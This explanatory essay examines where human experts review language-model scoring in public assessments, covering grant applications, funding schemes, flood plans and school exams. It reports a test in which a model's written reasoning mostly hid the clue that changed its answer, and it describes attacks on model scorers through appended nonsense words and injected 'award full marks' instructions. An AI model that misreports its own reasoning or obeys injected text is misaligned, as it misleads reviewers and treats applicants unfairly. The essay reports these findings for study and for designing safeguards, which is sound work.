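# Where experts must review language-model assessments in public decision-making

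## What is a language-model assessment, and where do experts take part in it?

Public bodies often have to judge many documents of the same kind against the same written criteria. Examiners mark answers, funding agencies grade applications, and emergency agencies check local disaster plans. A standardised assessment is a judgement of this kind that produces a score, grade or category. The rubric is the set of criteria together with the description of what earns each score. In a language-model assessment, a large language model (software trained on very large amounts of text to read and write prose) applies the rubric to each document. The model score is the score, grade or category it gives. A reviewer is the official or outside expert who checks that score or judges the case independently.

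The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* distinguishes software that replaces or assists human judgement from software that only confirms that an applicant is over 18 or has filled in every mandatory field. Language-model assessment belongs to the first group, although most rubrics also include questions that need no judgement.

One example is the rubric that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) uses for local hazard plans. On FEMA's *Plan Review Checklist*, the reviewer notes where the plan addresses each requirement, marks the requirement "met" or "not met", and explains in writing what the municipality must revise. Local applicants generally need an approved plan to receive FEMA project grants. FEMA's *Local Mitigation Plan Review Tool* (2025) for Littleton, Massachusetts, records that human reviewers refused to approve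 the town's plan on 22 April 2025. The plan contained no measures against dam hazards, hail, ice storms or landslides, although its own risk assessment included all four, and it did not make clear how costs and benefits had affected the ranking of measures. The town revised the plan, and on 5 June FEMA found it approvable, pending formal adoption by the town. A reviewer can find the missing measures by comparing two lists, but two competent reviewers could disagree about whether the town explained its weighing of costs and benefits well enough.

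### One plan from rubric to appeal

In an invented example, a ministry has to assess 2,000 municipal flood plans and uses a language model to score them. A municipality whose plan the ministry marks inadequate loses its eligibility for a grant. Experts can act at every stage a plan goes through.

Before any plan arrives, experts set the rubric by deciding what a plan must contain, what each part is worth and what counts as too little. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), a manual from the American testing organisation Educational Testing Service (ETS), also calls for sample answers, including unusual ones, that experts have scored by consensus. The manual calls for human raters to be trained, to pass a qualifying test and to be monitored as they score, since a written rubric alone does not make people score alike.

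Someone then turns the rubric into a prompt, the written instruction that the model receives along with the document. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes this step in two Portuguese funding schemes that used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In the scheme for companies that want to expand abroad, the prompt contained the guidelines that human evaluators follow. Applications were typically more than 50 pages long, and the evaluators also chose which parts the model would see for each task. That choice can also cause errors. If the invented ministry did not give the model the annex with the evacuation maps, the model would report the maps as missing.

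Experts can test the prompt against their own scores before anyone relies on it. *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (2026), which compares 25 models on urban planning questions, reports nine rounds of prompt adjustment in which the researchers compared automated scores with an expert panel's scores on 60 scenarios. The panel's scores served as reference judgements, the expert judgements against which model scores are measured.

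A reference judgement may itself be wrong. The same study cites earlier research by Stevens, Lyles and Berke, who found that reliability between people who rate the quality of plans typically lies between 0.60 and 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. The experts' working conditions also affect the reference. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) describes a test on transcripts from humanitarian work, in which two specialists set the reference with a detailed codebook and plenty of time. Routine coding in many aid organisations is less careful, so a model that does somewhat worse than the specialists may still do as well as the staff it would assist. A ministry that reports how well its model agrees with experts should therefore also report who they were and how long they had for each plan.

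Once the prompt is ready, the documents are submitted, and the software will not be able to read some of them. The other Portuguese scheme, which reimburses households for energy-saving home improvements, drew about 80,000 applications averaging eleven documents each. Roughly a tenth of the documents were in file types the software did not support, and reviewers received a notice to check those by hand.

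For each readable plan, the model returns a score and, if the prompt requires them, written reasons. The reasons help a reviewer find the relevant passages, but they are not a reliable record of how the model reached the score. Williamson, in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's qualifications regulator Ofqual, notes that even specialists cannot fully interpret how a language model generates a mark. The reviewer therefore has to check the reasons against the plan itself. Williamson also notes that the same answer may not get the same output twice. One remedy is to run the model several times and keep the most frequent result, though this does not correct a mistake that the model makes on every run. The humanitarian study ran each transcript through the model seven times in this way, and its best models gave the same code every time.

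A threshold then turns the score into "adequate" or "inadequate". Experts or officials set the threshold, and so choose which mistakes to risk. A stricter threshold fails more of the adequate plans but passes fewer of the inadequate ones.

Before the decision takes effect, a reviewer may judge the plan with or without seeing the model's score. Working from the model's output is faster but makes the reviewer somewhat less independent. In the Portuguese business scheme, the similarity between the model's summaries and the reviewers' own rose from 0.77 to 0.99 (where 1 is the closest match) once reviewers had the tool. Marques and colleagues take this as a sign of more standardised work. The similarity would also rise if reviewers simply kept the model's text, so the figure is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations. Panels, which often decide competitive grants, face the same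 choice. Their members can read the applications first or start from a list the model has already ranked.

After the decision, a municipality can appeal, and an expert can hear the appeal. In the household scheme, the share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4% after the tool was introduced, which Marques and colleagues read as a sign that evaluators made fewer mistakes. They may be right, though a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. Appeals also reveal only plans that were wrongly failed, because a municipality whose poor plan passed has no reason to complain. To find poor plans that passed, experts need to audit a sample of cases, drawn from both passes and failures by a known random procedure, and judge each case themselves.

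### Four ways to divide the work

Public bodies combine these points of involvement differently, and four arrangements cover most of what they do.

The model *advises* when an official receives its score, summary or recommendation and then decides each case. In the Portuguese business scheme, the model produced preliminary scores and justifications for selected sections, and officials decided each case.

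The model *screens* when its output determines which cases go on to full expert assessment. The Government of Canada gives the example of a tool that filters job applicants and sends only the strongest to interview. Screening can also happen within a single case. In the Portuguese household scheme, the software compared more than 80 checklist items per application with the supporting documents. If an applicant had claimed €1,323 and the invoice showed €1,254, the item went to a reviewer; if the figures matched, the reviewer saw "No Verification Needed". In a test on 200 samples, reviewers could skip about 76% of the manual checks. The system's outputs were officially only recommendations, and a person decided every application, but the software's result was final for most individual items.

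The model is a *second assessor* when it and an expert score the same case separately and someone investigates the disagreements. Williamson describes both a model that checks human examiners' marks and a model that marks first, with people re-marking all or some of the answers. This check is most useful when neither assessor has seen the other's score.

The model *decides alone* when its score takes effect without a person judging the individual case. Experts still write the rubric, watch the statistics, hear appeals and audit. Ofqual's rules currently do not allow this arrangement for a student's mark in the qualifications it regulates.

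It can be hard for outsiders to tell which arrangement a public body has chosen, as a current American system shows. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) pays out roughly $77 billion a year in grants. FedScoop's *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns* (2026) reports that HUD planned to launch an AI tool on 30 September 2026 to gather the invoice or contract behind every payment from a grant recipient to a supplier. *HUD is Planning on Hobbling Federal Financial Assistance for Housing* (Hanes, 2026) quotes contract documents under which the tool would write summaries, check compliance, and detect price discrepancies and possible fraud. Hanes calls the system a large language model, but the quoted passages mention only AI and machine learning.

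A tool that picks suspicious payments out of all payments is screening them. Hanes found no account of how HUD would handle false alarms, and the specialists who spoke to FedScoop worried that small recipients could not afford to contest errors. HUD's finance chief called a pilot with ten recipients a "great success". HUD's notice to software suppliers, *Unified Grants Systems* (2026), also says the pilot reduced manual work and made data more accurate, but HUD posted the notice on 18 March 2026, and it lists the pilot as ending in April. Neither statement includes an error rate.

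### Counting the errors

Calculating a model's error rate requires comparing its results with reference judgements. In the invented example, suppose that experts with enough time would find 600 of the 2,000 flood plans inadequate and 1,400 adequate, and, for the moment, that they would be right. The model's results compare with the experts' judgements as follows.

| Invented example: 2,000 flood plans | Model fails the plan | Model passes the plan | Total |
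|---|---|---|---|
| Truly inadequate | 540 | 60 (wrongly passed) | 600 |
| Truly adequate | 126 (wrongly failed) | 1,274 | 1,400 |
| Total | 666 | 1,334 | 2,000 |

Four measures come from this table:

- Accuracy is the share of all plans that the model puts in the right category: (540 + 1,274) / 2,000 = 90.7%.
- Sensitivity is the share of truly inadequate plans that the model fails: 540 / 600 = 90%.
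- Specificity is the share of truly adequate plans that the model passes: 1,274 / 1,400 = 91%.
- The share of failed plans that are truly inadequate, which statisticians call precision or positive predictive value, is 540 / 666 = 81%.

Accuracy is the most quoted of the four figures and the least informative. A model that passed every plan would be 70% accurate here, with a sensitivity of zero. The 81% figure matters more to a municipality that has just lost its eligibility, because it means that almost one in five of the failed plans deserved to pass.

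That last share also depends on how many of the plans are inadequate. Suppose only 100 of the 2,000 plans were inadequate, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. The model would rightly fail 90 plans and wrongly fail 171 of the other 1,900, so only about 34% of the plans it failed would be inadequate. If a ministry adopts a model from a country with weaker plans, a much smaller share of the plans the model fails may therefore be inadequate. There is also no general figure above which a model is good enough. ETS holds that the right threshold for a scoring procedure depends on how the scores are used and how much harm errors could do.

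The arrangement determines which of these errors an expert can catch. If the invented ministry let the model decide alone, all 126 wrongly failed municipalities would lose their eligibility unless they appealed. If experts read only the 666 failed plans, about a third of the total, they could restore those 126 but would not see the 60 plans that were wrongly passed. If the model served as a second assessor, experts would read all 2,000 plans and, if their judgements matched the reference, would disagree with the model on 186.

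Many rubrics produce points instead of a pass or a fail. Studies of these rubrics often report the correlation between two assessors' scores, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely the scores rise and fall together. Scores can be highly correlated without being equal. A model that scored every plan exactly ten points lower than the experts did would correlate perfectly with them but could still fail many plans that they would pass.

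The ten missing points are a systematic error, meaning one that repeatedly runs in the same direction or affects the same kind of case. Random errors have no such pattern. Over many cases, random errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out in the average, but that doesn't help a municipality whose plan was misjudged. We can't tell the two kinds of error apart from the table of totals, because the 126 wrongly failed plans might come from municipalities of every sort or mostly from small ones.

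Human review removes either kind of error only if the reviewers notice it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing the evidence against it. A reviewer who always did this would confirm the 126 wrong failures along with the 540 right ones, and the ministry's files would record a human check on all 666.

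## What speaks for and against letting a model do the scoring?

A ministry that fears its reviewers will approve whatever the model returns could have experts score every plan without the model. Advocates of automation answer that there are too few experts for the number of documents, and that the resulting delays harm applicants.

### The case for automation

Research funders have the clearest figures on rising applications. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which studies how research funding works, collected application numbers from 12 funders in six countries. RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports a 57% overall rise between 2022 and 2025, with increases ranging from 14% for postdoctoral fellowships at the British Academy to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. In the UK, competitive applications to the main public research funder have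 nearly doubled since 2017, while the success rate has fallen from 36% to 19%, according to *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026).

Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who carried out the RoRI analysis, think AI writing tools explain a significant part of the increase, because it began soon after ChatGPT launched in 2022. They also concede that nobody can yet pin down the link, as Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, points to another cause, tighter finances, which leave British researchers with fewer opportunities in some fields and more pressure to win each one. Rules on who may apply also matter. The European Research Council's grants for early-career researchers drew 7,710 applications in the call that closed in October 2026,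 a rise of 60.4% in one year according to The Brussels Times's *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026), but that call was also open to many more people. BayFOR's *ERC Work Programme 2027* explains that researchers could apply up to ten years after their doctorate, whereas previously they had to be between two and seven years past it.

*Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* argues that if applicants are allowed to use language models and reviewers are not, the funder risks poorer reviews or longer waits.

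Long waits can be expensive for applicants. The Portuguese scheme for energy-saving home improvements reimbursed households for money they had already spent. The Portuguese Ombudsman's *"More Sustainable Buildings". Ombudsman highlights structural problems with the programme* (2025) records that thousands of applications still awaited analysis two years after the deadline. An advocate of automation could fairly argue that many of these households would have preferred a quick answer with a right of appeal, even if it meant a few more mistakes.

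Advocates also argue that a model would treat municipalities more equally. If 20 experts share the flood plans, a municipality's result depends partly on which expert scores its plan, and experts often disagree. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) reports an average correlation of only 0.24 between reviewers of British grant applications. A single model with a single prompt applies the same rubric to every plan and does not tire over the course of 2,000 plans.

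A model is also easier to test than human assessors. Morley and Walland (2025), who work for the British exam organisation Cambridge University Press & Assessment, are wary of automated marking. But in *The ethics of deploying Large Language Models in high-stakes automarking*, they point out that researchers can run hundreds or thousands of repeated experiments on a model for far less money than with people. A ministry could submit one flood plan under 50 different municipal names and see whether the score changes, whereas human assessors would recognise the plan by the second or third copy.

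### What happened in Portugal

One of the two Portuguese schemes, for businesses, had €32 million for small and medium-sized companies that wanted to expand abroad. GPT-4o helped with six tasks, including summarising each application and finding contradictions between documents. Staff still did the tasks that required past applications or outside databases. They estimated that the tool could speed up their work by as much as 30%, mainly because of the summaries, but Marques and colleagues did not measure the time saved in this scheme.

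The model did less well on a task that required more judgement, which was to pick out the eligible activities in 764 past applications and label each one as marketing or organisational innovation. It agreed about 70% of the time with the reviewers, who had worked without AI, and more often with the companies' own labels. This makes it a weak check on how applicants describe their activities. Some of the disagreement may come from the reviewers, though. The model's agreement with them on which activities were eligible ranged from 58% with one reviewer, who had accepted far fewer activities than the others, to 85% with another.

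Assessing applications to the household scheme, which had a budget of €30 million, mostly meant checking documents. The software first converted the applicant's form into structured fields. GPT-4o then read the invoices, receipts and certificates and extracted values such as the price, the buyer's name or the power of the solar panels. The system compared these values with the form and the scheme's conditions, for example that a property record must be no more than six months old. It used fixed rules for some comparisons, such as checking whether one date came after another, and used the model for the others.

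A match was enough to clear an item. Marques and colleagues describe no additional filter for the model's confidence in its reading, so a match based on a doubtful reading would clear an item as readily as one based on a certain reading. The design offered some protection against false matches. In their published example prompt, the model receives the document without the applicant's figures, so it cannot simply repeat them.

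The software processed all 80,000 or so applications in less than three weeks, at an average of nine cents each, or roughly €7,200 in total. Staff still dealt with the flagged items and unreadable files, asked applicants for clarification about twice per application, and decided every case. This explains why productivity rose by only 20.1% although reviewers could skip about three quarters of the field checks. Marques and colleagues also present the gain as a cut of over 20% in the time per application. The two measures differ slightly, since a reviewer who needs 20% less time can finish 25% more applications.

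The researchers estimate that the tool took more than two months off the total evaluation time, but some of that saving may have come from reviewers getting faster with practice. Portugal's environment ministry, the Ministério do Ambiente e Energia, also told the Ombudsman on 14 November 2025 that it had brought in universities to speed up the assessments. If the universities were already helping during the period the researchers measured, they account for part of the saving. Reviewers who had helped to develop the tool valued it, and some experienced colleagues who joined later put their time savings at up to 40%, but others found it hard to use or lost confidence in it after false alarms.

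The two months also look small compared with the delay. On the date of the ministry's letter, 9,281 applications were still being assessed. The minister blamed the scheme's design, including its heavy demand for documents and its unclear technical requirements. Applicants whose grants exceeded a certain total also needed an energy certificate. To check whether someone had passed that limit, staff had to assess that person's applications in sequence, and faster reading does not remove the resulting queue.

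Marques and colleagues also claim a "negligible false-positive rate", where a false positive is an item that the software clears although it contains an error. They tested the software on about 7,000 fields from 200 applications. It handled 88% of the fields correctly, and most of the other results were mistakes that a reviewer would notice at once. Marques and colleagues call false positives rare but do not state a rate in the text.

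Even a low rate could add up. At 35 fields per application, as in the test, the whole scheme contained about 2.8 million fields, so one missed error per thousand fields would leave 2,800 errors. How well the tool works as a safeguard depends on the share of real errors it misses, which can be high even when false positives are a small share of all fields. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 100 of the 7,000 test fields contained a real error and the software cleared 20 of them. False positives would then make up 0.3% of all fields, but the software would have missed a fifth of the errors.

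Two choices add to the uncertainty. The team spread the test sample evenly across the types of home improvement, but heating systems and solar panels dominated the real applications, so the error rate across the scheme could differ. The team also gave priority to avoiding false alarms, which create work for reviewers, but a system that raises fewer alarms may miss more real errors. The test is good enough to support using the tool on invoices, where a typical missed error might cost the fund €69, as in the example of the €1,323 claim. It offers little evidence on whether a model can judge the quality of a flood plan.

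### Objections that better models may weaken

A common objection is that a model repeats its mistakes. In the invented example, suppose that 100 of the 2,000 municipalities rely on their regional authority's evacuation plan, as the rubric allows. A model that overlooks references to the regional plan would wrongly fail all 100. If 20 experts split the municipalities evenly and one of them made the same mistake, that expert would wrongly fail about five.

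The best reply is that a repeated mistake is easier to correct. Once someone notices it, the ministry can change the prompt and rescore all 100 plans, whereas no one may ever notice the five plans that the careless expert failed. Human errors cancel out for an applicant only if several experts score the same case, and experts who had the same training may overlook the same things.

But someone has to notice the model's mistakes, and some are hard to see. Morley and Walland describe an experiment by Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who gave five language models statements with the same content in Standard American English and in African American English, and asked for adjectives describing the speaker. The models produced negative stereotypes of African Americans from the dialect alone. GPT-4 chose positive adjectives when the prompt mentioned the speaker's race, so a test for open prejudice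 would have missed the problem. These models are now old, and a newer one may make fewer such errors, but it will still apply the remaining ones to every case of the same kind.

Critics also distrust the model's written reasons, because they can be fluent without describing what produced the score. Morley and Walland cite Anthropic's test of its early-2025 model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers asked the model the same questions with and without a clue to the answer. On one set of questions, when the clue changed the answer, the model's written reasoning acknowledged the clue only about 30% of the time. Similarly, a model might mark a flood plan down for its clumsy prose but write that the evacuation routes lack detail.

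Defenders of automation reply that people are opaque too, and that we overestimate how well we understand one another's decisions. Morley and Walland accept this but deny that the two cases are equivalent, because an examiner annotates the script, can explain a mark to a supervisor, and works within a system of training and accountability that gives others reason to trust the explanation. This argument about institutions is reasonable, but they offer no test of human examiners comparable to the test with the clues.

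A more practical reply is to make the reasons checkable, so that a reviewer does not have to trust them. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system for grant applications that divides 8 criteria into 37 subcriteria and 228 small aspects. The model judges each aspect and cites evidence from the application, and the system combines these judgements into a draft review that an expert can edit. The expert can see which judgements went into the result and check each one against the application. The expert still does not know why the model judged an aspect as it did, but that matters less if the expert can tell whether the judgement is right. The approach works best for aspects with a clear answer and less well for questions such as whether the town weighed costs and benefits well enough.

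Applicants can also learn to write for the model. Morley and Walland describe a test by Raina and colleagues (2024) in which GPT-3.5 rated summaries on a five-point scale. Adding four nearly nonsensical words to the end of a summary raised the average rating from 3.02 to 4.85. An applicant might also insert an instruction to award full marks, which the model could mistake for part of its prompt. As of 2025, Morley and Walland knew of no test of this second trick in exam marking. Developers can train separate software to filter out such text, and human examiners may become suspicious when the same odd phrase appears in several scripts. Better models should also be harder to fool with nonsense.

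Polished writing is a harder problem because it involves no trick that a filter could catch. The share of applications for Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships that fell below the quality threshold dropped from 20% in 2018 to 5% in 2025, according to Times Higher Education. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* links this crowding at the top of the scale to the spread of language models, although the evidence is mainly that the two happened at the same time. In Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026), Rees warns that if AI trained on the same past work both writes and reviews applications, the process will measure how well the applications imitate what funders rewarded before.

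Keeping the model out does not solve this, because human reviewers have to read the same polished texts. Rees and Wilsdon would give more weight to a researcher's record and less to the written proposal. Trattner and LaRosa (2026) point out in *AI exposes what grant review really measures* that records have their own bias, citing a Dutch study of early-career researchers whose applications had received nearly identical scores. Over the next eight years, those who had narrowly won a grant collected more than twice as much further funding as those who had narrowly lost. For the flood plans, a ministry could phone the people who are supposed to run the evacuation to check whether they have heard of the plan, which no model can tell from a well-written paragraph alone.

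### Objections that do not depend on accuracy

A model can apply a rubric perfectly and still reach a bad result if the rubric leaves out something that matters in an unusual case. Trattner and LaRosa give the example of a researcher who wants to study how AI-driven news systems serve speakers of a small language. There is no established dataset and no partner in the news industry. A rival proposes to study a widely used English-language system and already has data and preliminary results. A panel can reasonably call the rival's project more feasible, but if it always decides this way, nobody will create the conditions for studying the small language.

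Trattner and LaRosa write about human panels, so one could reply that the fault lies in the criteria and that people apply bad criteria too. But a panel member can argue that a criterion makes no sense for the case at hand. Suppose one of the invented municipalities plans to move every house out of the flood zone, and the rubric requires a maintenance schedule for flood barriers. A good model might flag the mismatch if prompted to. The municipality would still fail unless an official had the authority to depart from the rubric, and a ministry has to grant that authority whichever model it buys.

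Sometimes the rubric is also wrong for many ordinary cases. The organisers of the Portuguese household scheme changed the rule on energy certificates after the call opened. The Ombudsman's earlier notice, *‘More Sustainable Buildings’. Ombudsman suggests review of rejected applications*, describes the resulting exclusions as questionable. Software would have excluded the same people even if it had read every document correctly.

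Another objection is that people whom a public body turns down, such as grant applicants, are entitled to have their case considered by a person who understands what is at stake and can change the result. In September 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that a British cybersecurity call had used AI to reject half of its applications before anyone read them. According to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026), CRANE, the body behind the call, promised after a backlash to reassess all the applications. The backlash was against non-human review, so a low error rate alone would probably not have resolved it.

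Human assessment does not guarantee consideration either. People decided every application in the Portuguese household scheme, yet the Portuguese Ombudsman found inadequate reasons for decisions and difficulty communicating with the responsible services. If software checks the invoices, staff may have more time to listen to applicants. An appeal can also bring a case to a person who can change the result, at least for applicants who know how to appeal and are able to wait.

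These replies show that a human signature is not enough, but they don't remove the claim. It is strongest where the loss is serious and the criteria leave room for argument, as when a municipality loses its eligibility over the quality of its reasoning. It is much weaker where a household receives €69 less because the invoice shows a lower price, provided that somebody will correct a misread invoice. It hardly applies to a municipality whose plan passes, although its residents have an interest in whether the plan is any good.

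The last objection is that experts who stop assessing may lose the ability to check the model's assessments. Morley and Walland expect experienced markers to notice suspicious answers because they can compare them with those of previous years. A marker who has not read the earlier answers cannot make that comparison. In the invented example, experts who read only the 666 failed plans would see a distorted sample, since about 81% of those plans are inadequate, compared with 30% of all 2,000. They might gradually forget what an ordinary adequate plan looks like. Better models would increase this risk, because a ministry that rarely finds an error has less reason to keep its experts in practice.

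The ministry can respond by having its experts score some plans from scratch every year, both passes and failures, before they see the model's result. It need not preserve every skill this way, since few people would miss the ability to compare thousands of invoices by hand. How quickly the more important skills fade is uncertain. The Portuguese tools had been in use for little more than three months when Marques and colleagues wrote, too short a time to show whether the reviewers' judgement had suffered.

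## How closely do model scores match expert judgements?

When experts score some plans without seeing the model's result, the ministry can compare the two sets of scores. Researchers have made this comparison for grant applications, school examinations and responses to public consultations, and the match ranges from weak to close. The choice of model explains only part of this variation. The match also depends on how easy the task is to score and how much the experts agree with one another.

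### Grant applications

In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall and colleagues tested six models on 2,267 applications to four British research funding calls from 2023, two in the social sciences and two in engineering and the physical sciences. Because the applications were confidential, the researchers had to run publicly downloadable models in a secure environment without internet access. The models were four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, the largest with 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and two models that reason in writing before they answer, DeepSeek R1 32B and Qwen 3 32B.

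Outside reviewers had scored each application from 1 to 6. Applications with a high enough average went to a funding panel, whose members gave their own scores from 0 to 10 before they met. The models received the funder's published criteria in a short and a long version, each with five slightly different wordings of the request, and the researchers averaged the ten scores. The two reasoning models were slow, so they received only the long version. An average contains more information than a single run. If a model gives an application four 4s and one 5, the average of 4.2 places it slightly above an application that gets a 4 every time.

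Gemma 3 27B came closest to the experts, but its scores were too high and too close together. In the first engineering call, its scores averaged 4.70 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.29, while the reviewers' average scores had a mean of 4.37 and a standard deviation of 0.82. Thelwall and colleagues therefore used rank correlation, which measures only how similarly two assessors rank the applications.

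Gemma 3 27B's rank correlation with single reviewers was only 0.19, compared with 0.24 between one reviewer and another. Its mean rank correlation with the reviewers' average score was 0.26, but this isn't directly comparable with the 0.24, because an average of several reviewers' scores is less noisy than one reviewer's score.

| Rank correlation | Model with single reviewers | Reviewers with each other | Model with single panellists | Panellists with each other |
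|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering, first call | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| Engineering, second call | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Social sciences, first call | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Social sciences, second call | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Mean | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

The model falls much further behind the panellists, but they had received the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own. Some of their agreement therefore comes from information the model lacked. The model read only the vision and approach sections of each application, although the criteria also covered the team, budget, ethics and data management. It might have done better with the full text.

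Thelwall and colleagues also estimate that, if the reviewers' average is right, someone who relied on Gemma 3 27B to pick the better of two applications would choose correctly 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. They consider this too weak to replace experts at the panel stage, but suggest that a model could replace one of the initial reviewers or help to find the weakest applications.

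*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) reports similar results for an older and smaller set of 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. Gemma 3 27B again did best, with scores that had a correlation of 0.33 with the experts' average scores. This result used only the titles and summaries, and using the full text did not improve it. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the models were guessing from patterns and not evaluating the proposals in any meaningful sense.

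In the same study, the six models agreed more with one another (0.34 on average) than with the experts (0.22). The models probably share some errors, so a ministry that used one model to check another would miss some of them.

### Why disagreement among experts limits the correlation

No scorer can agree fully with reviewers who disagree among themselves. We can estimate the limit on agreement for the British applications by assuming that three equally reliable reviewers score each one. We also assume that each score is the sum of a judgement shared by all reviewers and a personal error, and that the errors are unrelated to the shared judgement and to each other. The results are approximate because the formulas are for ordinary correlations, whereas the British figures are rank correlations.

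Two reviewers' scores have only the shared judgement in common, so a correlation of 0.24 between them means that the shared judgement accounts for 24% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in one reviewer's scores, and personal error accounts for the other 76%.

- Averaging three reviewers leaves the shared part at 0.24 and reduces the error to 0.76 / 3 = 0.253. The variance of the average is therefore 0.493.
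- A perfect scorer, who always gives the shared judgement, has a correlation of √(0.24 / 0.493) = 0.70 with the average.
- One more human reviewer has a correlation of 0.24 / √0.493 = 0.34 with the average.

Gemma 3 27B's 0.26 therefore compares with 0.34 for another human and 0.70 for a perfect scorer. On the same assumptions, a single reviewer's scores correlate with the shared judgement at √0.24 = 0.49, and the model's at about 0.38.

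This supports the suggestion that a model could replace one of the initial reviewers. The average of three reviewers' scores has a correlation of 0.70 with the shared judgement. Replacing one of them with the model would lower this to about 0.66, and dropping one without a replacement would lower it to 0.62. The funder would first have to stretch the model's scores to the same spread as the reviewers' scores, or they would hardly affect the average. The model's errors would also have to be unrelated to the reviewers' errors, which nobody has shown.

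Disagreement between experts does not fully explain the models' weak results in the Swedish data. Two panels scored the same 26 applications, and their scores had a correlation of 0.62. At that level of agreement, a perfect scorer would have a correlation of √0.62 = 0.79 with a single panel, compared with 0.33 for the best model. The 0.62 is uncertain because it comes from only 26 applications, but even at the lower end of its confidence interval, 0.32, a perfect scorer would reach 0.57.

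The calculation also treats any judgement the reviewers share as correct, even a biased one. If they all favour fashionable topics, a scorer rated perfect will too. Some of the disagreement it counts as error may reflect the reviewers' different expertise. A hydrologist and an emergency planner might each find a different serious fault in the same flood plan, and a model that predicted their average score perfectly could still miss both faults.

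### Examinations

Models come much closer to experts when the rubric states exactly what earns each point. In *Evaluating Open-Ended High-Stakes Examinations with LLMs*, Jauhiainen and Garagorry Guerra (2026) had GPT-4o grade 1,016 answers from the geography paper of Finland's school-leaving examination. Students had to describe three types of rainfall. For each type they could earn one point for the name, up to three for explaining how the rain forms and one for saying where it typically occurs. GPT-4o received the official grading guidelines and the relevant textbook passages. It graded each answer five times, and the most frequent grade counted.

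GPT-4o's grades correlated at 0.87 with the official ones, which came from several rounds of human grading. On a scale from 0 to 15, GPT-4o matched the official grade in 23% of cases and came within two points in 75%. It was off by five points or more in 3%, or about 30 students. More than half of its grades were above the official grade, and fewer than a quarter were below it.

The correlation is high partly because the question was simple. The official guidelines list 24 keywords, and the variety of keywords in an answer had a correlation of 0.83 with the official grade. A simple keyword count would therefore have ranked the students almost as well as GPT-4o did. GPT-4o had trouble when students' vocabulary did not match their understanding. In 1.8% of answers, the human graders marked students down for misusing keywords that GPT-4o had accepted. In another 1.6%, they gave credit for understanding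 that GPT-4o had missed because the answer contained few keywords.

Jauhiainen and Garagorry Guerra also report that translating answers into English raised the share of grades within two points from 75% to 85%. But they translated only the 254 answers on which GPT-4o had been off by three points or more. The grades for the other answers could not get worse, so the overall share could only stay the same or rise. To find out whether translation helps, they would have to translate all the answers, or at least a random sample.

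The gap between the Finnish 0.87 and the British 0.26 also has causes other than the rubric. The Finnish answers ranged from worthless to perfect, with 41 zeros and 64 full marks, and assessors agree on an order more easily when cases differ that widely. Most grant applications come from trained researchers and are more alike. The Finnish and British results also came from different models.

Estonian essays fall between these two cases, because their rubric is detailed but calls for more judgement, such as whether a title is captivating. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) used 781 essays by ninth-graders and 764 by twelfth-graders from a national trial examination. Two people had graded each essay on nine criteria, for a maximum of 27 points. The models judged each criterion in a separate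 prompt so that the spelling score, for example, could not influence the argument score.

On the ninth-grade essays, GPT-4o's totals differed from the two human graders' average by a mean of 2.66 points. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini was almost as close, at 2.68, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was off by 4.24 and marked too harshly. On the twelfth-grade essays, which were harder for the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash was off by 3.35 points and GPT-4.1 by 4.97.

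GPT-4.1's total scores for the twelfth-grade essays were on average 4.68 points too high, and almost all of its error was in this direction. A prompt telling it not to be lenient reduced the excess only to 4.27 points. The correlation would not have revealed this excess. An examination board could subtract it from every score, but only after human graders had marked enough essays to measure it. If the invented ministry failed every plan below a fixed score, the same leniency would let many inadequate plans pass.

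Karjus and colleagues conclude that the models always stayed within the range of the human scores, but their results contradict this. On the ninth-grade essays, 68% of the best model's totals fell within the range, and on the twelfth-grade essays, 36% of GPT-4.1's did. They also define the range generously, adding up the lower of the two human scores on each criterion to get the bottom and the higher to get the top. Suppose both graders give an essay 16 points in total but differ by one point on six criteria, each being stricter on three of them. The range then runs from 13 to 19, although the two totals are identical.

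Human grading in the real Estonian examination is not very consistent. Two experts grade each twelfth-grade essay, and a third steps in if their scores differ by more than 30%. In 2024 this happened with 8.5% of 7,672 essays. That year 96 students appealed, and 60% of them received a higher score. Students who appeal have usually spotted something wrong, so the 60% figure doesn't apply to essays in general, but it shows that the official grade is an imperfect reference judgement.

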